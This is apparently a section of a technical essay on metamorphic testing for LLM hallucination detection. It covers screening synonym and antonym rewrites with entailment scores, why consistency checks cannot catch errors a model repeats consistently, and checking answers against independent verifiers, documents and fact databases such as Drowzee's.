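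A stricter check is whether the source and the rewrite entail each other. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, turn this into a score for a source input *x* and a rewrite *x*′:

$$\text{entailment score} = \min\{\,e_{x \to x'},\; e_{x' \to x}\,\}$$

The first term is the probability that *x* entails *x*′, as estimated by a small model trained for this task. The second is the probability that *x*′ entails *x*. Because the lower of the two is used, a rewrite passes only if entailment is likely in both directions.

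Each direction guards against one of the errors described earlier, and neither requires knowing the correct answer. "The bridge opened in 1932" does not entail "The bridge opened in May 1932", so the first term rejects the added detail that could cause a false alarm. "The bridge opened in the 1930s" does not entail "The bridge opened in 1932", so the second term rejects the lost detail that could cause a miss.

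#### How much difference screening makes

Chen and Besenk tested small models trained to classify film reviews, news articles and software issues. They deleted or weakened the word that most influenced a model's decision, or inserted a distracting word, and counted how often the classification changed. They then kept only rewrites that had an entailment score above 0.08 and passed a second filter, which removed unnatural language.

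For film reviews with the most influential word deleted, screening reduced DistilBERT's failure rate from 17.57% to 1.71%. When a language model wrote the changes instead, the rate fell from 7.10% to 2.54%. On software issues, most failures from language model rewrites remained after screening, and the rate fell from 11.08% to 8.48%. Drift evidently inflates failure rates by different amounts depending on the task and the rewriting method.

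The entailment check also rejects good rewrites, so some of the failures it removed were probably real. Chen and Besenk recruited people online to judge whether rewrites preserved the correct label. The false-positive and false-negative columns in their results table appear to be swapped, since only the reverse order gives the 94.7% precision they report. The results with the columns corrected are as follows.

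| | Label preserved | Label changed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 179 | 10 | 189 |
| Rejected | 66 | 42 | 108 |
| Total | 245 | 52 | 297 |

The check removed 42 of the 52 faulty rewrites, which raised the share of valid ones from 82% to 95%. It also removed 66 good rewrites, more than a quarter of the good ones. In MetaQA, a tester would have to replace each rejected rewrite, because dropping it could leave unequal numbers of synonym and antonym rewrites, which would bias the hallucination score.

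#### Where to set the bar

A threshold of 0.08 is very low. It accepts a rewrite even if the entailment model gives only a 10% probability that one statement follows from the other. Chen and Besenk set it at the point where raising the threshold began to remove failures more slowly, so the choice depended partly on how many failures it kept.

Their illustrative examples show that rewrites can pass the filters even when they change the meaning. Changing "superb" acting to "good" acting scores 0.74. Changing "a fresh perspective" to "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective" scores 0.65 and also passes the language filter. The first change is harmless if the task is only to label a review positive or negative, but it would weaken the claim in a factual statement. The annotators judged only whether the label still applied, so the 94.7% precision doesn't measure how often rewrites keep the full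 meaning.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) uses a much stricter test for paraphrased questions. GPT-4.1-mini first judges whether a paraphrase asks for exactly the same information, and then an entailment model must score the pair at least 0.75 in both directions. Scores from different entailment models aren't strictly comparable, but a threshold in that range is a more sensible starting point for checking facts. The method also discards paraphrases that share too many words with the original, because a paraphrase can easily keep the meaning by copying the wording.

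### Screening antonym rewrites

Two-way entailment in this form doesn't work for antonym rewrites. A correct negation never follows from the original, so the check would reject every good rewrite. Accepting rewrites with low scores instead would reject double negations but also accept any unrelated sentence.

An antonym rewrite has to pass two tests of its own: the two statements can't both be true, and they can't both be false. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, defines consistency between a statement and its negation in this way. With *p* for the original and *q* for the rewrite, the condition is

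$$(p \lor q) \land \neg(p \land q)$$

The left half excludes the case where both are false, and the right half excludes the case where both are true. The next table applies the two tests to "The bridge opened in 1932".

| Antonym rewrite | Could both be true? | Could both be false? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge did not open in 1932. | No | No | Keep |
| The bridge opened in 1933. | No | Yes, if it opened in 1931 | Reject, could cause a miss |
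| The bridge did not open in June 1932. | Yes, if it opened in May 1932 | No | Reject, could cause a false alarm |
| The bridge closed in 1932. | Yes | Yes | Reject, could cause either |

Many existing checks cover only the first test. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026), which builds a benchmark for search systems, has a language model negate statements. A separate query then checks whether the original and the negation could both be true. If they could, the model tries again, up to three times. Another query checks whether the negation reverses the meaning, which may catch some contraries, but no query checks directly whether both could be false. "The bridge opened in 1933" could therefore pass as the negation of a statement that gives a different year. That may be good enough for a search benchmark, but it would cause MetaQA to miss some hallucinations.

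A simple rule can help with sentences that contain words such as "all" and "some". *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) compares these words in the two texts and classifies the pair by its logical pattern. The rule distinguishes pairs with "all" and "some are not", which are true contradictions, from pairs with "all" and "none".

Entailment can cover both tests after one extra step. A valid antonym rewrite has the same meaning as the negation of the original, so the tester can put "It is not true that" in front of the original and check this new sentence against the rewrite in both directions:

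$$\min\{\,e_{\neg x \to x'},\; e_{x' \to \neg x}\,\}$$

The original and the rewrite can't both be true if the rewrite entails the negated original, and they can't both be false if the negated original entails the rewrite. If the original is "The bridge opened in 1932", the rewrite "The bridge opened in 1933" meets the first condition but not the second, because the bridge could have opened in some other year.

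This relies on an entailment model that reads negation correctly, which small models often fail to do. A tester can instead ask a stronger language model the two questions in the table and have it describe a situation in which both statements are true, or both false. That description is easier to check than a bare Yes or No.

### Who should judge the rewrites?

MetaQA uses one model for every step, and by default, LLMORPH also uses the model under test to generate the rewrites. If that model also screened its rewrites, the same mistake could affect both the rewrite and the check. For example, a model that treats "biennial" as meaning twice a year might rewrite "The festival is biennial" as "The festival takes place twice a year" and then label the two sentences equivalent.

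A different model is less likely to share the mistake. Zheng and colleagues recommend using different model families to generate tests, run them and judge the results, and having several models check each other's work. *perturber* (2026), a service that rewrites text for robustness tests, follows part of this advice. Llama 3.3 70B, a stronger model than the one that produced the rewrites, judged 313 pairs three times each. It rated all the formatting changes as preserving the text's meaning, but only 74% of the word-level changes. The researchers also measured how much each text had changed, to make sure the judge wasn't just approving near-identical sentences.

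The judge's instructions can be strict and simple. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) defines equivalence for its judge as having the same intent, constraints and meaning, with no requirement added or removed. It keeps only the rewrites that the judge marks as equivalent.

Judging negations is harder. Yoon and colleagues had people and GPT-5.6 Luna check whether the negation in a question applied to the whole statement. Human and model verdicts agreed in 203 of 240 cases (85%), but mostly on questions both judged good. At least one side found a fault in 55 cases, and both found one in only 18 of those. A model that agrees with people in most cases may still miss many faulty rewrites.

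Chen and Besenk report only moderate agreement among their human annotators about which rewrites were valid and fluent. If someone reads 100 violations and finds 62 real ones, the measured rate is accurate to within about 10 percentage points, before allowing for such disagreements. A tester could still use a sample of that size to tell whether false alarms come mainly from the rewrites or from the verifier. Screening can reduce only the false alarms that come from the rewrites.

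## Which hallucinations can the method not see?

The method can't detect consistent errors, which are false answers that the model supports under every rewording. They get a hallucination score of 0, the same as a well-known truth. More rewrites don't help, because the model makes the same mistake in all of them. Outside evidence from a different verifier, a document or a database can expose these errors.

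### A myth that scores 0

Suppose a model answers that a goldfish's memory lasts only three seconds. This is a myth, since goldfish can remember things for months. If the verifier firmly treats the myth as true, it gives the same verdicts as it would for a true answer, such as "Goldfish breathe through gills."

| Kind of rewrite | False answer | True answer | Verdict on each | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
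| Synonym | Goldfish remember things for only three seconds. | Goldfish use gills to breathe. | Yes | 0 |
| Synonym | Three seconds is the full span of a goldfish's memory. | Gills are the organs goldfish breathe with. | Yes | 0 |
| Antonym | A goldfish's memory does not last only three seconds. | Goldfish do not breathe through gills. | No | 0 |
| Antonym | It is not true that goldfish remember things for only three seconds. | It is not true that goldfish use gills to breathe. | No | 0 |

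The other six rewrites follow the same pattern, so both answers score 0 and pass. Even if the verifier answers in line with the myth just 90% of the time, independently for each rewrite, the score reaches 0.5 only about once in 600 checks.

The same verifier would also flag the correct answer. If the model answered that goldfish can remember things for months, the verifier would reject the synonym rewrites and accept the negations, so the true answer would score 1.

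### Why consistency can't prove truth

In *Relational Response Fields*, Song (2026) proves a general version of this problem and calls it consistency blindness. If two sets of answers satisfy the relations equally well, a method that measures only how well the relations hold can't determine which set is true.

To apply the theorem to MetaQA, we can write the verdicts as numbers, with Yes as 1, Not sure as 0 and No as −1. The original answer counts as *z*<sub>0</sub> = 1, because the model asserted it. A synonym rewrite should get the same number and an antonym rewrite the opposite one, so the amount by which each relation fails, its defect, is

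$$d_i = z_i - z_0 \ \text{(synonym)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad d_i = z_i + z_0 \ \text{(antonym)}$$

MetaQA's penalty is always half the size of the defect. For example, a No to a synonym rewrite gives a defect of −2 and a penalty of 1. The hallucination score therefore depends only on the defects, which is the case the theorem describes.

Let *z* be the list of all verdicts and *D* the linear operation that turns it into the list of defects. If *h* is a change to the verdicts that leaves every defect the same, then *Dh* = 0 and

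$$D(z + h) = Dz + Dh = Dz$$

The method gets the same input for *z* and for *z* + *h*, so it can't be right about both. For example, with the original answer, one synonym rewrite and one antonym rewrite, the correct verdicts are (1, 1, −1) if the answer is true and (−1, −1, 1) if it is false. Both lists have defects of (0, 0).

Adding randomness to the method doesn't help. If *ẑ* is the method's estimate of the correct verdicts, Song shows that

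$$\max\{\,\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat z - z\rVert,\ \mathbb{E}\lVert \hat z - (z+h)\rVert\,\} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h\rVert$$

In words, the average error in at least one of the two cases is no smaller than half the distance between them.

A low score can still be useful evidence that an answer is true. If a model gives nine consistent true answers for every consistent false one, an answer that scores 0 has a 90% chance of being true. But the score can't show which of the answers that score 0 are false.

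#### More paraphrases or one independent fact?

Extra rewrites help when the verifier misjudges only some of them. The original answer and ten rewrites give eleven verdicts, so the majority is right if no more than five are wrong. If the verifier makes the same error on every version, all eleven verdicts are wrong, and another rewrite only adds another wrong verdict.

An independent fact does help. If a laboratory study shows that goldfish remember for months, the correct verdict on the original answer is No, and the synonym and antonym relations then determine the correct verdict on every rewrite.

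Song calls such facts anchors and measures their effect with a margin. If *A* is the operation that compares the answers with the anchors, and at most *k* answers are wrong,

$$\gamma_k(D, A) = \min_{h} \frac{\sqrt{\lVert Dh\rVert^2 + \lVert Ah\rVert^2}}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

where *h* ranges over all nonzero changes to at most 2*k* answers. The limit is 2*k* because two different explanations of the same data, each with *k* wrong answers, can differ in 2*k* places. A margin of 0 means that some error leaves no trace at all. For two equivalent statements without an anchor, γ<sub>1</sub> is 0, because shifting both answers by the same amount changes nothing the method can measure. An anchor on one of them raises it to 0.62.

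In Song's simulations, repeating each relation 16 times left the margin at 0.309 once the weights were adjusted so that copies didn't count as new information. Adding anchors to six separate pairs of answers raised the margin from 0 to 0.524 and made it possible to recover the correct answers exactly.

The theorem is proven, so it holds for any model, but Song's experiments cover only 128 arithmetic problems and 64 coding tasks on four fairly small models (Phi-3-mini and three versions of Qwen2.5). They include no factual questions. The main test also placed exactly one real wrong answer among three correct ones, which excludes consistent errors by design. The experiments therefore don't show how often such errors occur.

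### Why can a model catch its own errors?

MetaQA uses the same model to write an answer and to judge it. It can still catch hallucinations because models sometimes give an answer and then reject it when it is presented as a statement.

*Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example. In September 2023, ChatGPT correctly answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. In another test, models wrote one correct and one misleading answer to each factual question, then picked the correct one in a separate query. GPT-4 picked the answer it had written as the correct one 95.3% of the time, and the weaker Alpaca-30B did so 79.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4's average consistency over five kinds of task, including arithmetic and following conflicting instructions,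 was only 75.8%.

Reasoning models seem to give fewer conflicting answers. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked models for examples and non-examples of concepts such as slant rhyme, then used a separate query to have them classify what they had written. GPT-4o's two outputs conflicted in 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's in about 30%. For the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 2% or less.

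The gap is also small on well-known subjects. In *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025) had five models write two true and two false statements about each of 1,000 popular films and 1,000 novels. When the models later judged their own statements, their verdicts matched the intended labels 91% to 99% of the time, excluding "I don't know" replies. GPT-5 was the most consistent.

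Some of the same models accepted falsehoods far more readily in conversation. When a user asked about "the scene with the Hitler reference", GPT-5 confirmed that the scene existed for 46% of the films, although only about 12% have one. A neutral verification query like MetaQA's puts less pressure on the model to agree.

A small gap can still matter for detection. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are false, and the model would reject 5% of all its answers if asked to judge them. If every rejected answer is false, the model can catch a quarter of its hallucinations. But none of these three studies measured how often a model rejects the false answers it gives in good faith, which is the figure a tester needs.

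#### Recognising a fact before recalling it

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) offer an explanation for the gap. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, and tested them after each pass through the training text. The models learned to judge whether a stated answer was correct before they could produce it. At some points in training, their judgements were well above chance, but they could recall almost none of the answers.

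Further training on unrelated facts widened the gap again. The models quickly lost the ability to state the invented facts but could still recognise many of them. A model may therefore guess a wrong name when asked an open question but reject that name when it appears in a statement.

Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash using real data from 2002 to 2024. The data covered stock index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, which differ in how much people write about them. The models could neither recall nor recognise the right value when there was very little coverage. They could recognise it but not recall it when there was more, and could do both when there was the most. MetaQA should be most useful in the middle range, where the verifier can recognise a right value that the answer failed to give.

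The experiment also shows how a consistent error could form. After enough repetition, the models both stated and accepted the invented cures. A falsehood repeated often enough in ordinary training text could have the same effect.

Updated facts cause a related problem. When Davidson and colleagues retrained the models with a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but accepted both it and the old one as correct. If such a model gave the outdated answer, its verifier might accept the synonym rewrites. The study didn't test negations, so it is unclear whether the antonym rewrites would expose the problem.

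#### What happens if training closes the gap

Part of the gap comes from how common a phrase is. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct names for a sudden blockage of blood to the heart, but a model is much more likely to produce the first. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, correct for this by comparing how likely the model is to give an answer *y* to a question *x* when asked for a correct answer and when asked for an incorrect one:

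$$s(y \mid x) = \log p_{\text{correct}}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{incorrect}}(y \mid x)$$

A phrase that is merely common gets a high probability in both cases, and the subtraction largely cancels this out. Something similar may explain why a model repeats a popular myth but rejects it when judging whether it is true, though the study didn't test myths.

Rodriguez and colleagues then trained models so that this score ranked answers in the same order as the models' own judgements of those answers. The training improved the separation of correct from incorrect answers by up to 7.3 percentage points over the best earlier method on tasks such as coding and following instructions. If developers adopt this training widely, models should make fewer of the errors they can already detect. A larger share of the remaining errors would then be consistent, so MetaQA would find fewer of them.

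### How common are consistent errors?

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted errors that models repeat. For each question, they took a model's main answer at temperature 0 and sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. They counted a self-consistent error if the main answer was wrong and all 16 answers had the same meaning. This test is looser than requiring a model to uphold its answer under every rewording, because the question stays the same. For example, a model mostly repeated the 10% brain myth when asked the same question again, but did not uphold it under MetaQA's rewrites.

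Tan and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors, which a model repeats across samples, stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the errors in larger models. All nine models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

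They also compared detectors on the two kinds of error. The table shows the average AUROC (0.5 is chance) over four models and two question sets.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the words in the answer | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Classifier on the model's internal states | 0.89 | 0.75 |
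| The same, plus a second model's internal states | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy does worse than chance on self-consistent errors because the researchers selected wrong answers that barely vary between samples. Some correct answers do vary, so the wrong answers look more certain than the right ones.

Of these methods, asking the model whether its answer is true is the most similar to MetaQA. It scored 0.66, which is weak but above chance, so the models could recognise some of the errors they kept repeating. This fits both MetaQA's advantage over SelfCheckGPT on common misconceptions and the many hallucinations it missed, including about half of GPT-4o's. However, the MetaQA experiments don't show how many of the missed hallucinations were consistent errors.

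### Using a different verifier

Different models often make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, the larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time, though its answers in the other cases were not necessarily correct.

Tan and colleagues gave the answer to a second model and trained a small classifier on that model's internal states. They compared four choices of second model on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions.

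| Second model | Second model alone | Both models combined |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.825 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |

The figures are AUROC on self-consistent errors, and the first row uses only Qwen2.5-7B's own internal states. A large model from another family worked best, but even the small ones helped a little. The second model needs only the text of the question and answer, so a tester could also use this approach on answers from a closed model. But the classifier has to be trained on examples with known answers, and MetaQA doesn't.

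A simpler option is to let another model give MetaQA's verdicts. Judges from different companies do disagree. In the experiment by Dutta and colleagues, Claude Opus 4's verdicts matched its own labels for 93% of its film statements, while the four other models' verdicts matched those labels for 85% to 87%. Some of that difference may come from errors that only Claude accepts as true, and some from the other models knowing less about the details Claude chose. Without an independent answer key, we can't tell how much each contributes.

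Detection also depends on how the tester combines two verifiers' scores. If the original model accepts a false answer on every rewrite and the second model rejects it on every rewrite, their scores are 0 and 1, and the average of 0.5 only just reaches MetaQA's threshold. Taking the higher score would catch the error by a wider margin, but would also flag every true answer that the second model wrongly rejects.

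A second model can share a popular myth with the first, because models from different companies learn from much of the same public text. The 9.6% figure comes from science and trivia questions, and the overlap could be much higher on questions about common misconceptions.

### Checking against documents

A document is a more reliable check on the model's answers if its content doesn't come from the model. With a biology textbook as its source, MetaRAG would catch the goldfish myth even if the model confirms it from memory, provided the system retrieves the right page and the verifier bases its judgment on that page.

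A web page that repeats the myth would instead confirm the error. Text that the same model wrote earlier could do the same, because it may contain the same mistake. Song recommends anchors that people can check independently, such as running a program or substituting a solution back into an equation, over judgements from another language model.

### Building the tests from known facts

Another tool, *Drowzee* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), starts with facts and derives questions whose answers follow from them by logic. It tests a model with these questions instead of checking an answer that a user has received. Because each question has a known answer, the tool can catch a false answer however consistently the model repeats it.

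Drowzee starts with about 1.6 million facts on 54,483 people, places and other entities, collected from Wikipedia and its companion database Wikidata. A logic program then applies five rules to produce new facts.

| Rule | Starting facts | Derived fact |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Bob Dylan won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature. | "Bob Dylan did not win it" is false. |
| Symmetry | Haruki Murakami is a different person from Haruki Uemura. | Haruki Uemura is a different person from Haruki Murakami. |
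| Inverse | Richard Brautigan influenced Haruki Murakami. | Haruki Murakami was influenced by Richard Brautigan. |
| Transitivity | Kyoto is in Japan, and Japan is in Asia. | Kyoto is in Asia. |
| Composition | Two people each took part in the First World War. | They took part in the same war. |

Templates turn the derived facts into yes/no questions, including versions with synonyms and antonyms. For instance, a model should answer yes when asked whether Crohn's disease and Huntington's disease could share similar symptoms, and no when asked whether their symptoms are totally different.

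The answers are reliable only if the starting facts are true. The paper illustrates the negation rule with the claim that Murakami won the Nobel Prize in 2016, which it uses elsewhere as an example of a hallucination. If the method started from that claim, the rule would mark a correct denial that he won as wrong.

#### Checking the reasons as well as the answer

Drowzee asks the model to list the facts behind its answer. It turns these into a network, with entities as points and relations as links, and compares the network with one built from the database. If *E*<sub>model</sub> and *E*<sub>known</sub> are the two sets of links, their similarity is

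$$J = \frac{|E_{\text{model}} \cap E_{\text{known}}|}{|E_{\text{model}} \cup E_{\text{known}}|}$$

The tool compares the entities in the same way and reports a hallucination if either similarity is below 0.8. It counts a refusal to answer as correct.

This can expose false reasons behind a correct answer. Llama 2 7B correctly answered that General Dmitry Karbyshev and the physicist Louis Bernacchi had taken part in the same war. But it also stated that Karbyshev was born in 1960 and fought in Chechnya, when he actually died in 1945. Checking only the yes/no answer would have missed these errors.

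The rule can also penalise a good explanation. If the database has four relevant links and a model lists all four plus two other true ones, the similarity is 4/6, or 0.67, and the tool reports a hallucination. Drowzee made no mistakes on 100 test cases that people had already verified, but that is a small sample.

#### Results on six older models

Li, Li and colleagues ran 7,200 tests on six models that have long since been replaced by newer ones. GPT-4 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 24.7%, followed by Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B, then GPT-3.5 at 42.1%. The two smallest models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, did worst, with rates of up to 59.8%. Questions built with the transitivity rule caused the most hallucinations.

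These rates don't measure consistent errors. About half of the hallucinations came from faulty reasoning, often about dates and the order of events, rather than from a false belief about a single fact. Each question was also asked only once in the main tests, so the results don't show which errors a model would repeat if the question were worded differently.

*Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning* (2025) describes a later version of the tool that adds rules about time and can generate some rules automatically. Like the original, this version can test only what its database contains. That works well for birthplaces, prizes and borders, which can be stored as links between two entities, but a claim about how long goldfish remember things is much harder to express that way.
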